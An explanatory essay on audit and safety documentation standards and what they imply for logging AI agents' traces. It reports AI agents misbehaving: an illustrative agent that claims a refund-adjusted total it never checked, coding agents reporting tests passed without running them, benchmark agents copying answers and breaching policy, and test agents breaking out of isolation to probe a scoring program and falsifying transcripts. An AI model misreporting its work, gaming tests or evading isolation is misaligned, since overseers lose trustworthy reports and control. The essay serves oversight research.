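# The costs of exhaustive documentation, and whether AI agents should record everything they do

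## What does a documentation standard ask for, and what is an agent's trace?

Documentation is the record people make of their work so that someone else can understand it, check it or take it over. In some occupations the law or a regulator requires it. Auditors keep files on how they examined a company's accounts, doctors write notes on their patients, and safety engineers explain in writing why they think a design is safe. People in these jobs have long complained that much of what they write is for inspectors and adds little to the work. People are now having the same argument about AI agents, which are systems built on language models that carry out tasks over many steps. Agents can record nearly everything they do, and some researchers and regulators want them to. Auditing is a useful first example because its standard-setters have stated in a few lines how much record is enough.

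### The experienced-auditor test

An audit of financial statements is an independent check that ends in a signed opinion. ISA 230 is the international standard for the file behind that opinion, and national regulators publish their own editions. Paragraph 8 of the British edition, the Financial Reporting Council's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 230* (2025), requires a file from which "an experienced auditor, having no previous connection with the audit" could understand what the auditors did, when and how extensively they did it, what they found, and how they settled the significant matters that came up. The Irish edition, IAASA's *ISA 230* (2023), has the same test. The file need not make sense to a layman, because the standard defines an experienced auditor as someone with practical audit experience and a reasonable grasp of audit processes, the rules, the client's business environment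 and the reporting issues in its industry.

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets standards for the auditors of listed companies and inspects their work. Its *AS 1215*, in the version that takes effect on 15 December 2026, contains nearly the same test and also requires the file to "clearly demonstrate that the work was in fact performed".

The American rules are strict because of the Enron scandal. On 16 October 2001 Enron, an energy trader, announced a quarterly loss of $618 million, and within two months it was bankrupt. Meanwhile, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had destroyed more than two tons of papers in roughly four weeks, according to the ABA Journal's *Of Motives and Memos*, after an Andersen lawyer advised the Houston partners to comply with the firm's document retention policy. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *The Corporate and Criminal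 Fraud Accountability Act of 2002* (2002), a report on one of the bills that followed, found that accountants had no clear statutory duty to keep even their most basic work papers. Congress created one in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The Supreme Court later unanimously overturned Andersen's conviction for obstruction of justice, according to SCOTUSblog's *Decision in Arthur Andersen v. United States*, but the new duties remained in force.

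The shredding led to two kinds of rule. The SEC's *Retention of Records Relevant to Audits and Reviews*, issued in January 2003, made firms keep relevant records they had already created for seven years, but did not require them to create any. The PCAOB's standard, which Compliance Week's *SEC Approves PCAOB Standard for Audit Documentation* also traces to the shredding, told auditors what to write in the first place. A duty to keep papers would have been enough to address the shredding. The reasons attached to the PCAOB's *AS 1215* (2004) show that the Board also wanted audit files its inspectors could follow, because they were about to start reading them. Its experienced-auditor test began as a statement of what a reviewer needs. The Board took it from the General Accounting Office, whose staff had long reviewed government audits in which they had played no part.

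The test is whether the documentation is sufficient. Paragraph A7 of ISA 230's application guidance states that it is "neither necessary nor practicable for the auditor to document every matter considered", and paragraph A4 lets auditors leave out superseded drafts, duplicates and notes of preliminary thinking. When the American board, the PCAOB, was drafting its standard, commenters feared that auditors would have to record every conversation and every passing conclusion, which they thought would add volume without quality. The PCAOB replied that auditors need not document each conversation or interim conclusion, since early conclusions may rest on incomplete information. How much they need to document depends, among other things, on the risk of a misstatement and on how much judgement the work took.

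Under both standards, an auditor who finds significant information that conflicts with the final conclusion must still record the conflict in the file. The Board also considered adopting a presumption from California law that work missing from the file had not been done. It dropped the presumption, but an auditor with a gap in the file must still produce persuasive other evidence that the work was done, and an oral explanation alone is not enough.

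Auditors often hear a slogan that, taken literally, requires more than ISA 230 does: "If it isn't documented, it isn't done." *Write it right, write it once* (Gardner, 2025) repeats it in a magazine for British chartered accountants. Gardner, an audit partner, has a fair reason for using it, since reviewers give no credit for good work they cannot see.

### What an agent leaves behind

An agent acts through tools such as a browser, a file system or a command line. Each action, such as opening a page or running a test, is a tool call. The agent's language model reads and writes text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word.

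Suppose the manager of a small charity asks an agent to work out what the charity spent on train travel in March, after refunds, and enter the figure in the budget sheet. The agent's run might go as follows.

| Step | Tool call and result | What the agent writes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | List the expenses folder: 14 file names | "I'll find the March card statement." |
| 2 | Open the statement: 212 rows | (nothing) |
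| 3 | Search the rows for "rail": 9 payments, £1,146.20 in all | "Nine train payments in March." |
| 4 | Open the refunds file: error, permission denied | "Refunds don't change the March total." |
| 5 | Write 1,146.20 into the budget sheet: done | "Entering the total." |
| 6 | Read the cell back: 1,146.20 | "The sheet is correct." |

The run ends with a message to the manager: "Train travel in March came to £1,146.20 after refunds. The budget sheet is up to date."

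The middle column is the log, in which the surrounding software records tool calls and their results. The right-hand column is narration, which the agent writes about its plans, reasons and steps. The log and narration together make up the trace. A full trace leaves nothing out, so here it would include all 212 rows of the card statement. At twenty tokens a row, that is more than 4,000 tokens, though only nine payments are relevant. The closing message is the agent's report, and it may well be the only part the manager reads.

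Developers use "transcript", "trace" and "trajectory" loosely. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, treats all three as names for the complete record of an attempt, including the model's reasoning and tool calls. hamel.dev's *What is a trace?* (2025) defines the term similarly and warns that each vendor of monitoring software defines it differently. Neither definition separates what the software captured from what the agent wrote, which is the distinction that matters most to a reviewer. The report to the charity's manager is wrong, or at least baseless, because the agent never saw the refunds. A reviewer can't see this from the agent's narration at step 4, because the error appears only in the log.

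*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, describes a similar case in which an agent placed an order based on a headline that had never appeared in the source feed. The only evidence for the agent's rationale and its stated confidence of 90% was the agent's own report. The other fields came from records the agent could not change, and the reviewer used those to find the fault. The survey concludes that a rationale records what an agent claims about its motives, not why it acted.

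Some problems cannot be found from an agent's log alone. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives a teaching example in which a firm states that a person approves every external email. For one email, the agent's log holds a confirmation from the chat window, but the separate server that issues permissions has no grant for that email. A log with a valid signature and every entry intact can also lack an event, because no field in a record reveals something that nobody recorded. Zhao borrows a distinction from auditing between checking that recorded events happened and checking that every event was recorded. The second check needs another record that the agent does not write and that every relevant action must reach, such as a mail gateway's delivery log.

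### The costs of a record, and two ways to review it

Keeping records imposes four burdens: writing them, storing them, reading them, and giving up other work to do so. These burdens can change independently. American rule-makers produced figures only for storage. The SEC estimated that its retention rule would take about one extra hour per listed client, or $1.65 million across some 850 firms. Accounting firms thought that estimate was too low. One large firm put its existing retention costs at about $4.5 million and expected them to double if it had to keep all the financial data that clients sent it. The SEC replied that it had not intended to require this, and narrowed the rule.

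The work that documentation displaces is harder to measure. Drawing on twenty years in internal audit, Kuhn (2025) writes in *Building a Better Auditor* that new auditors usually document too much, which takes time from the advice and insight they are there to give. Kuhn thinks experienced auditors tend to write too little. These are one practitioner's impressions, unsupported by measurement.

An agent captures a log without effort, but narrating its work uses tokens, and therefore money and time. Assembling the trace need not delay the answer. OpenAI tells developers that its system builds traces after the agent's turn ends so that the answer can appear first. A user who acts on the answer immediately may do so before there is a trace to read. Reading is no faster than before, and a longer trace takes longer to read.

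How useful it is to read a trace depends on the kind of review. A review of form checks that the required items are in the file, while a review of substance checks whether the work and its conclusion are right. The charity's trace would do well in a review of form because it shows that the agent opened the statement, mentioned refunds, entered a total and read it back. A reviewer of substance would stop at the error in step 4 and open the refunds file. The same reviewer might also question step 3, since a search for "rail" would miss tickets from any seller without that word in its name.

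Audit inspectors make a similar distinction in their own reports. Under the PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures*, Part I.A of a report lists audits in which the firm lacked sufficient evidence for its opinion, and Part I.B lists other breaches of the standards. The distinction is blurred because inspectors base both kinds of finding largely on the auditor's file. They can also interview the audit team and read the company's public disclosures, but they have no direct access to its books and often cannot tell whether its accounts were wrong.

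Reviewers of agents can often check the work more directly. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. If an agent says it has booked a flight, the test is whether the airline's database holds a reservation. Likewise, the charity's manager could add up the fares on the card statement without reading any trace.

### Applying the audit test to an agent

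In the charity's case, the experienced outsider would be a bookkeeper who knows how agents use tools and how they fail, and who did not help set this one up. The bookkeeper should be able to reconstruct the request, the agent's permissions, the files it opened, the search it ran and what came back. The failed attempt to access the refunds file belongs in the record under the minimum that both audit standards set, because it undercuts the conclusion. An audit file names the people who did and reviewed the work, so an agent's record would need to give the model's version, its configuration and any human approval. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives a similar list of what an auditor needs to determine: what the agent did and in what context, whether that broke a stated policy, who is responsible, and how far to trust the record.

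Most of the 212 rows are not on that list. Under AS 1215, an auditor who tests every cheque over $10,000 may name only the journal and the threshold. The equivalent here would be "rows containing 'rail' in the March statement", provided the statement remains available and unchanged.

Some current guidance for agents goes well beyond this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to capture inputs, tool calls, outputs and reasoning, including the plans an agent rejected. Rejected plans resemble the preliminary thinking that ISA 230 lets auditors discard. The stricter advice for agents may be defensible. Inspectors can question an audit team about its thinking, but a second run of the same agent may differ from the first, and a model asked to explain an old run can only produce new text about it.

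The analogy is weakest on who does the recording. Much of an audit consists of conversations and judgements that software can't capture as they happen, so auditors must write the record themselves and choose what goes in. According to ISA 230's guidance, this is a benefit because writing down a significant judgement reinforces its quality. An automatic log doesn't give an agent this benefit, and it makes exhaustive recording, which the audit standard-setters dismissed as impracticable, easier than selective recording. The SEC saw no reason for auditors to copy and keep every client record they had read, but a full trace includes a copy of everything the agent has read unless somebody decides to leave it out.

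## Why would anyone want everything an agent does recorded?

The charity's manager had only a baseless two-sentence report to rely on. The simplest argument for keeping the whole trace is that agents' reports usually contain little detail, and a reader can't tell from the report alone when that matters.

### What the agent's report leaves out

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' reports with logs from 5,851 sessions in which developers used the agents to work on their own software. The median session contained 59 tool calls, and the median report made four claims about them.

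To measure what the reports omitted, the researchers had a language model split each one into separate claims, such as "fixed the date parser". They then matched each claim to at most one action in the log. Simple rules handled claims that named a file or command, and a model placed most of the others. Omission is the share of actions that no claim refers to:

omission = 1 − (actions that some claim refers to ÷ all actions)

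In the 5,115 sessions that had both a report and a log, the report left out an average of 90.6% of what the agent did.

That figure sounds worse than it is, because each claim can match only one action. Four claims can cover at most four of 59 actions, or 7%, however well the agent chose them. (The average is higher because some sessions were short.) The claim "I updated all twelve configuration files" would count as one action mentioned and eleven omitted. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich accept that reports are bound to be shorter than logs, since a report covering every action would be as long as the log. They want to know how much shorter the reports are and what they omit.

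Their second measure has the same ceiling. They gave a model each report without the log and asked it to list the actions the report implied, using six types such as reading, writing and running commands. They scored the list against the log with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises invented and missing items. The mean was 0.202, which they describe as recovering about a fifth of the log. But a faultless list of four actions scores only 2 × 4 ÷ (4 + 59), or 0.13, against a log of 59. The score also ignores which files the agent touched.

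The individual cases are more worrying than the averages. One agent reported that all tests passed, but it had run none, and the relevant part of the log contained only text searches through the test files. Another said it had created a pull request, which is a proposal to merge code, when it had only looked at existing material. About a third of all claims were about outcomes like these. A reviewer can confirm from one line of the log that an agent ran the tests, but needs every line to establish that it didn't, because any missing line could have recorded the test run. This is a better argument for a complete log than the 9% figure.

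Nobody knows how common it is for reports to make claims that the log doesn't support. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a model to judge the claims that their rules could not settle, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model accepted 67% of those claims, while the hand check accepted 36%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.185. The researchers therefore drew no conclusion from the model's overall finding that 35% of claims lacked support. The hand-checked figure can't be used as an overall estimate either, because the 99 claims were not a random sample. A lenient grader would not weaken the finding that reports omit actions, though, because it would only overstate how many actions they mention.

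The study also looked at what agents report after they change course. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but instead reads the file, edits it twice and stops. It then reports reading, editing and testing. Two of the three planned steps appear in the log in the planned order, so the divergence between plan and work is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33. All three reported steps match the plan but only two match the log, so the study's repair index is 3/3 − 2/3, also 0.33. A positive index means the report resembles the plan more than the work.

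The median index was zero across the 2,327 sessions with a plan, a log and a report, so reports did not generally lean towards the plan. But the index tended to be higher the more agents diverged from their plans (rank correlation 0.55). Where agents had abandoned most of the plan, their reports tended to resemble the plan more than what they had done.

Part of that rise follows from how the index is calculated. If the log contains every planned step in order, anything in the report that fits the plan must also fit the log, so the index can be positive only when the agent strays from the plan. Straying doesn't guarantee a positive index, which suggests that some of the drift is real, but the correlation probably overstates it. The index also compares only the order of types of action, so it doesn't show that the reports were wrong about outcomes.

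Straying from the plan did not predict whether the developer later changed the agent's code. Reports from sessions that needed such changes omitted only about 1.6 percentage points more of the log than reports from other sessions. It is therefore normal for a report to leave out much of the log, and a reader can't use such omissions as a cue to open it.

### What a score can hide

Researchers and companies also judge agents with benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that an agent passes or fails. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that these scores cannot support the conclusions people draw from them. The paper uses "log" to cover the agent's instructions, reasoning and tool calls, as well as the grader's decision.

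They describe three threats. A score may misstate what the agent can do, either because the agent found a shortcut or because the test was faulty. A correct score may still predict little about real use, where the tools, time limits and users are different. And a pass may conceal something harmful that the agent did along the way. Kirgis and colleagues read hundreds of logs and collected cases from other evaluators, including these:

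| Test | What the score suggested | What evaluators found in the logs |
|---|---|---|
| Research questions on the web | The agent worked out the answers | It had found the benchmark's own dataset online and copied them |
| Fixing bugs in real software | The agent fixed the bug | It could look up a later state of the same code |
| Cybersecurity challenges | The agent lacked the skill | The test setup lacked software packages, and adding them raised performance by 10% |
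| Another cybersecurity test | The agent lacked the skill | The model had refused to continue |
| Web tasks with a policy to follow | The agent succeeded | Nearly 40% of successful tasks involved a breach of the policy |

Their own case study used τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent plays a customer service worker, talks to a simulated passenger and changes bookings under a written policy. They measured how often 13 models completed a task correctly on all five attempts. They started with tasks that almost every model failed and tasks on which stronger models did worse than weaker ones. Two language models then compared the traces of failed runs with the policy and the answer key, and the researchers checked each task by hand.

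Half of the 50 tasks were flawed. In nine the answer key conflicted with the policy, in eight the instructions were ambiguous, and in eight the database or the grading was wrong. One tool, for instance, charged for a cabin upgrade without changing the cabin. When the researchers dropped the flawed tasks, the average score rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies that the models had consistently passed under 2% of the flawed tasks. But the researchers searched only failed runs, so they could not find tasks that agents had passed when they should have failed, and 40.0% may be too high.

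The traces also showed differences between models with similar scores. On 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated passenger pressed the agent to break the airline's policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both old models by now, had roughly equal benchmark scores, but GPT-4 Turbo broke the policy about four times as often, which would matter to an airline choosing between them.

Critics could reply that designers should build better benchmarks. Kirgis and colleagues agree in principle, but they doubt that designers can foresee every shortcut, particularly as tasks get longer. They also reject the view that a success counts however the agent achieved it, because a benchmark is meant to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, and a copied answer is poor evidence of that. This argument is convincing for tests, but less so for a single job whose result somebody can check directly, as the charity's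 manager could. Even then, checking the total would not reveal that the agent had opened the payroll file while working on it.

A more practical objection is that long traces are expensive to read, and evaluators who use language models to read them may introduce new errors. Kirgis and colleagues think that close reading of a few traces is still worth more than extra test runs, though they give no figures for the comparison. They say that close reading most often fails because context is missing. For example, an evaluator needs all the instructions an agent was working under to decide whether it cheated.

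### Investigating after something goes wrong

An evaluator who finds a gap in the record can run the test again with better logging, but someone investigating an accident usually has to work with whatever the software recorded at the time.

Researchers have asked for fuller records as agents have become more capable. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) defined activity logs as records of "certain inputs and outputs", which investigators could use to trace a harm to its source. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) extended the definition to all inputs and outputs, including the web pages an agent read, its reasoning and the actions it planned. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) called for recording as much of the agent's context as possible, along with the origin of any outside data that entered it. The shared reasoning is that an investigator may need to know what information the agent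 had when it went wrong, and nobody knows beforehand which page or step will matter.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they had found a way to exchange messages through the internal service they used to install software packages. Anyone deciding in advance which events to record might reasonably have left out package installation as routine.

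METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three outside researchers reconstructed the episode over six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files. The record changed the explanation of the episode, which would matter to someone trying to prevent a repeat. The Decoder had earlier relayed OpenAI's account that the agents broke in to steal solutions to a cybersecurity benchmark. METR, which evaluates AI systems independently, concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to learn how the scoring program worked.

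A complete record was hard to get, even with the developer's cooperation. The researchers had pointed out gaps in the transcripts, so OpenAI supplied a fuller set for their third visit, but a small share of the activity was still missing. Agents had also falsified small parts of some transcripts. There was so much material that the researchers had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They spent roughly $400,000 in computing credits.

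The need to investigate harm later sets no clear limit on what to record or how long to keep it, because any step of any run might turn out to matter for as long as harm could still come to light. *Visibility into AI Agents* notes that slow or diffuse harms may call for long retention, but acknowledges that developers can sometimes keep logs only briefly. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* suggests keeping logs longer where incidents are more likely or could be more severe, even if nobody has reported one. It also recommends redacting personal information from incident reports and giving investigators fuller logs when they need them. *Beyond Predictable Paths* lists reducing the volume of stored data while protecting it from tampering among the open problems.

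This argument supports capturing and storing the record, which nobody needs to read unless something goes wrong. It supports a complete log more clearly than it supports longer narration, which uses tokens and is the agent's own account of its work. Reasoning is harder to classify as one or the other. METR relied on it to infer motives, but most developers have nothing comparable. Only 11.5% of the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied contained any reasoning text, and half of those passages were no longer than about 40 characters. A developer's full trace may therefore lack the part an investigator would most want.

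### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires logging for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, but it requires much less than a full trace. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 12*, such a system must be able to automatically record, throughout its lifetime, events "relevant for" identifying risks or substantial changes to the system, monitoring it after it goes on sale, and supervising it in use. Whether an agent is high-risk depends on its use, and one that adds up train fares would ordinarily fall outside the category.

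Article 12 gives a fixed minimum list for only one use, remote biometric identification, such as recognising people from camera footage. The log must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Even this list does not include faces that matched nobody.

The Act also sets how long logs must be kept. Article 19 (reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu) covers providers, the companies that supply a system, and *Article 26* (European Commission) covers deployers, the organisations that use it. Both groups must keep the automatic logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

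None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU adopted an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, because technical standards and national authorities were running late. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include biometric identification, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

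*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, interprets Article 12 as calling for more than ordinary logs. It argues that a list of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors is not enough where people and AI share high-risk work, because many failures there come from confusion over who was responsible for what, or from oversight that nobody exercised, and system logs capture neither. It proposes a minimum record of the interaction rather than a record of everything.

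Because of the word "relevant", the provider must decide, when it designs the logging, which events will matter later. Anyone who accepts the argument from later investigation will doubt that the provider can know this, so a cautious provider may log everything.

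## Why do people document more than their readers need?

A provider who logs everything to be safe is doing what auditors and safety managers have done for decades. People who keep records risk blame if they leave out something that is wanted later, but the unnecessary items they add mostly waste other people's time, so they have a reason to record more than their readers want.

### The writer's sum

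Suppose an auditor is deciding whether to add one more note to a file. Writing it takes 2 minutes. There is a 1 in 200 chance that leaving it out will cause trouble with an inspector or a lawyer, and the auditor would then spend 40 hours (2,400 minutes) answering questions and reconstructing the work. Leaving the note out therefore loses the auditor 12 minutes on average, more than the 2 minutes it takes to write, so the auditor adds it.

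Now suppose that 15 people will read the file, and that the note takes each of them a minute and tells them nothing they need. It costs 17 minutes in all, 2 for the writer and 15 for the readers, and saves 12. The auditor made a sensible choice that wasted time overall. In general:

the writer gains if: chance of trouble × cost of trouble > time to write the item

everyone together gains if: chance of trouble × cost of trouble > time to write the item + time all the readers spend on it

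With these figures, the writer benefits from adding a note whenever the chance of trouble is above 1 in 1,200, but the note is worthwhile overall only when the chance is above about 1 in 141. When the chance is between those two figures, the writer adds a note that should be left out.

The numbers are invented, and the result depends on how many people read the note. It breaks even with ten readers and is well worth adding with two. The example also assumes that readers can't skip the note, that their time is worth as much as the writer's, and that the note's only benefit is preventing the 40 hours of trouble. A note that also helped a reader catch a mistake could easily be worth the extra five minutes.

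The last assumption is that the 40 hours would be a net loss. If the note only shifted the trouble to a colleague, the auditor would still save an expected 12 minutes, but the colleague would lose the same amount, and the 17 minutes would bring no overall benefit.

An employer who pays both the writer and the readers ought to want fewer notes, but time lost by 15 people, a minute at a time, is harder to notice than a 40-hour inquiry.

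### What auditors do when they expect an inspection

*PCAOB Inspections* (Westermann, Cohen and Trompeter, 2019) draws on 55 surveys and 20 interviews, collected between 2012 and 2017 from auditors of different ranks and firms. Respondents described the PCAOB's inspectors as prosecution, judge and jury at once. Passing an inspection mattered so much that auditors had adopted what the researchers call "functionally stupid" practices, including excessive documentation and a box-ticking approach that left less room for critical thinking. Some respondents also thought the emphasis on process had reduced attention to technical accounting.

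The same auditors thought that inspections had improved audits. Both opinions deserve some skepticism, because people who dislike inspections have a motive to call the paperwork excessive, and auditors have a motive to say that audits have improved. The study did not measure how much of a file was unnecessary.

There is firmer evidence that auditors adjust their effort to the chance of being checked. Large audit firms also inspect their own work, and *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort* (Aobdia and Petacchi, 2023) found that teams could often predict these inspections. They put extra effort into the audits that the firm later selected, which made a good rating more likely. After a good rating they returned to their earlier level of effort, and after a bad one they worked harder on that client's later audits.

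The researchers changed their minds about whether the extra effort did any good. An earlier working paper, *Do Audit Firms' Internal Inspection Programs Have Teeth?*, found no associated change in the quality of clients' financial reporting and suggested that the teams might simply have become less efficient. The published version reports some evidence of better reporting in the year of the inspection. It also found later improvement after bad ratings, provided the PCAOB had not judged the firm's inspection programme deficient.

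In *The Impact of the PCAOB Individual Engagement Inspection Process*, Aobdia found a similar response to the regulator's own inspections. When inspectors found a serious deficiency in one audit, the firm put more effort into auditing that client and other clients of the same office or partner. When they found none, the firm later put less effort into the audit, and the quality of the client's financial reporting fell.

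That last result is evidence against the view that auditors work harder only for show, because cutting back on pure show should have left the quality of the accounts unchanged. But effort includes checking as well as writing, so we can't tell from these findings how much of the extra time went into the file. They support the first half of the writer's calculation, that auditors do more when they expect a gap to hurt them, but they don't establish that the extra work was unnecessary.

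### How safety work accumulates

Safety researchers have studied how such additions build up over years. In 2018 Drew Rae, David Provan and colleagues gave the name "safety clutter" to procedures, documents, roles and activities that are carried out in the name of safety but don't make work safer. In the Safety Labs by Slice interview *How To Reduce Safety Clutter*, Rae said they had never run a dedicated study of it. They pooled their researchers' observations from weeks and months of watching people work in different organisations, then showed their tentative conclusions to safety practitioners to see which ones the practitioners disputed.

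They describe a ratchet in which safety work is easier to add than to remove, and far more events prompt an addition than a removal. Accident investigators nearly always recommend doing more. Rae could think of one exception, the inquiry into the Clapham Junction rail crash in London, which named the accumulation of railway rules as one of the causes. Auditors don't ask a company to comply with fewer requirements. A draft report also tends to grow on its way up the hierarchy, because each manager wants to contribute something.

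Rae became interested in the subject after hearing a general manager for safety complain about "take 5s", short risk checks that workers complete before starting a task. The manager could have introduced them overnight with no evidence that they worked, but dropping them would have required the board's approval and evidence that they didn't work.

The 2018 paper recommended controlled trials as a solution. Rae's group has since run some, and Rae considers the results quite conclusive in showing that certain activities did not work as people believed and were even harmful. The companies that had gone to considerable trouble to support the trials kept the activities anyway. This fits the writer's calculation, because a manager is probably more likely to be blamed for the next accident after removing a form than after leaving it in place.

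Rae and colleagues distinguish three forms of clutter, one of which is duplication, or doing the same job twice. In their worst example, a subcontractor's worker had to attend five inductions before starting on a site. Each organisation had its own auditors to satisfy, so each needed its own proof of attendance.

Generalisation means applying a rule where it doesn't fit. Rae heard of a manager who had to confirm that a site was following all ten of a company's essential rules, including the one for working at height. Nobody there was working at height, so the manager asked someone to put up a ladder so that there would be something to check.

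Over-specification means adding so much detail that a procedure becomes longer than the job warrants or no longer suits it. On the podcast The Safety of Work, Provan described a 28-page instruction for spraying weeds on a concrete path with a biodegradable product that any supermarket sells.

Rae also suspects, tentatively, that regulators make the problem worse when they set a goal and let each company choose how to meet it. This freedom should reduce paperwork, but the company must then show outsiders that its choices are adequate, so it writes documents mainly for them, such as the safety case for Britain's Nimrod aircraft. When Rae's group checked who opened companies' electronic safety manuals, it was mostly the safety department preparing for an audit.

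### Clutter on building sites

Lim, Lingard and colleagues (2025) later found much the same in Australian construction when they interviewed 18 people, including contractors, clients, regulators and union officials, for *Decluttering Safety*. Several talked about the safe work method statement, a written plan for doing a high-risk job. A consultant said people add to it after each incident or near miss and never take anything out, until it runs to as many as 50 pages. An employers' representative said nobody read statements of 60 to 90 pages, so companies had introduced a short card covering the same hazards, and workers now had both documents.

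Interviewees attributed much of the excess documentation to fear of liability. One regulator said that companies keep old procedures because they worry about being held responsible if they change one and an accident follows. Union officials described employers using the paperwork to blame a worker who had signed a form incorrectly. In that case the document only shifts the loss from the employer to the worker, so it has no overall value to justify the time it takes. Extra paperwork can also hurt the company that wrote it. One contractor pointed out that if a worker does a physical check but doesn't complete the written record, the company has broken its own rules.

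For *Safety clutter*, Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues (2026) held three day-long focus groups with 29 experienced practitioners, and one researcher spent about 200 hours with crews on 11 building sites. They too heard that requirements are easy to add and hard to remove, and that companies often respond to a serious accident with a blanket rule that reaches well beyond the original danger. But they define clutter more narrowly, as waste in how people carry out an activity. One supervisor described a crew that heard about heat risk in three meetings on the same day for the same task, though the first warning may well have been useful. An activity that is clutter on one site can be valuable on another, so a company can't safely decide what paperwork to cut by copying another company's list.

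It is uncertain how much harm clutter does. Rae says this is where the evidence is weakest, Raheemy and colleagues say that nobody has established a direct causal link between clutter and serious injuries, and Lim and colleagues note that the effects of removing supposed clutter are untested. There is better reason to believe that clutter takes up time. One contractor told Lim's team that in some weeks perhaps 70% of working time went to administration and 30% to work on site.

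Regulators can also loosen requirements. In September 2026 the PCAOB voted to ease QC 1000, its standard for how audit firms control the quality of their own work (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB relaxes QC 1000 quality control standard*). The Board's chairman, Logothetis, had said that firms, particularly small ones, doubted whether some provisions contributed much to audit quality (*Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at Forum for Auditors of Small Businesses*). Each audit firm bore enough of the cost to complain, and a single body could change the rule, but most readers of long files have neither advantage.

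But regulators who demand less can expect suspicion. The same month, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) raised the possibility that PCAOB inspectors were under pressure to overlook problems at the largest firms.

### The lawyers' reply

Lawyers who defend auditors would say that 40 hours is far too low. In *Audit documentation*, Eckstein (2025) warns that a claim can take hundreds or even thousands of hours, usually of a senior person's time, and can also raise insurance premiums and drive away clients and staff. Claims, complaints and reviews depend largely on the audit file, and an explanation written afterwards carries much less weight than a record made at the time. Eckstein runs a firm that sells advice on managing such risks, but the argument about timing is sound, because an auditor already facing a claim has a motive to remember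 the work favourably.

If a missing note could lead to 1,000 hours of trouble, adding it would be worth the 17 minutes even if the chance of that trouble were only 1 in 3,500. But one missing note will rarely cause an entire claim. More often it will make an existing claim harder to defend, so the 17 minutes should be weighed against that extra difficulty rather than the full 1,000 hours.

Eckstein's advice also goes beyond writing more. Several of the shortcomings on the list are in what auditors did write, such as last year's planning papers carried forward unchanged, or the vague conclusion that "debts are reasonable". Much of what Eckstein wants added, such as how the auditors challenged management and why they reached a judgement, is what an experienced outside auditor would need anyway.

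Rae, who is not a lawyer, doubts that safety paperwork protects companies in the same way. Rae thinks an accident is close to proof that a company failed in its duties, and that the best protection is evidence of a sincere effort to meet them. Papers produced only to cover the company could be very damaging in court. Even if the paperwork worked, spending $100,000 on it to avoid a possible $50,000 fine would be a poor investment. Rae thinks people who mention the law often want protection from colleagues' criticism, or reassurance that they made the right decision.

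The two are partly discussing different disputes. A claim against an auditor usually turns on whether the auditor took enough care, which a file can show directly, whereas a form signed before an accident is weak evidence of whether the site was safe. Defensive writing is reasonable when a dispute is likely or would be very expensive, and when nobody could reliably reconstruct the facts later. It should record something the writer did or decided. It also does less harm in a part of the file that everyday readers can skip, because they then don't spend the 15 minutes reading it.

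### Who would have these incentives with an AI agent?

The researchers above studied people, so applying their findings to AI agents is inference.

Any tendency for an agent to write too much would have to come from its instructions or its training, because an agent doesn't lose 40 hours or its reputation when something is missing from a record. If a developer trained an agent with a grader that gave credit for mentioning certain checks, the agent would probably learn to mention them even when no reader needed to know, and possibly even when it hadn't made them. This would resemble box-ticking by auditors, but without the fear of blame.

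The developer's position is closer to the auditor's, since customers, regulators and courts may ask for records after an accident. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, which lets the provider choose what to log, also looks like the goal-based regulation that Rae describes. Adding an item to a log also takes very little effort. If it took one second of someone's time instead of two minutes, the developer would gain from adding it whenever the chance of trouble was above 1 in 144,000. But a log that nobody opens takes up no reading time, so unneeded detail matters most in what people have to read, such as the narration or the agent's report.

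Developers also have a reason to record too little. Eckstein's argument depends on the file showing careful work, but a full trace could also show that a developer had ignored a warning. Arthur Andersen's staff shredded papers, and a developer who feared a lawsuit might prefer short retention periods or fewer logs.

The deployer or its staff often have to read the record, so the deployer has more reason to keep it short. The charity's manager in the train-fare example asked for the record, would have to read it, and would gain nothing from padding. A large company might act differently. If its software records that an employee clicked "approve" before every action, the company can blame that employee when something goes wrong, even if nobody could have read everything the employee approved. The union officials in Lim's study described the same use of signatures on building sites.

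Documentation requirements for AI agents could accumulate quickly. After an incident, a developer can add a line to an agent's instructions in seconds, such as "always list the files you could not open", and it will apply to every run, including those that involve no files. The line should be easier to remove than a form on a building site, because the developer can compare results on the same tasks with and without it. But the companies in Rae's trials had similar comparisons for their forms and kept them.

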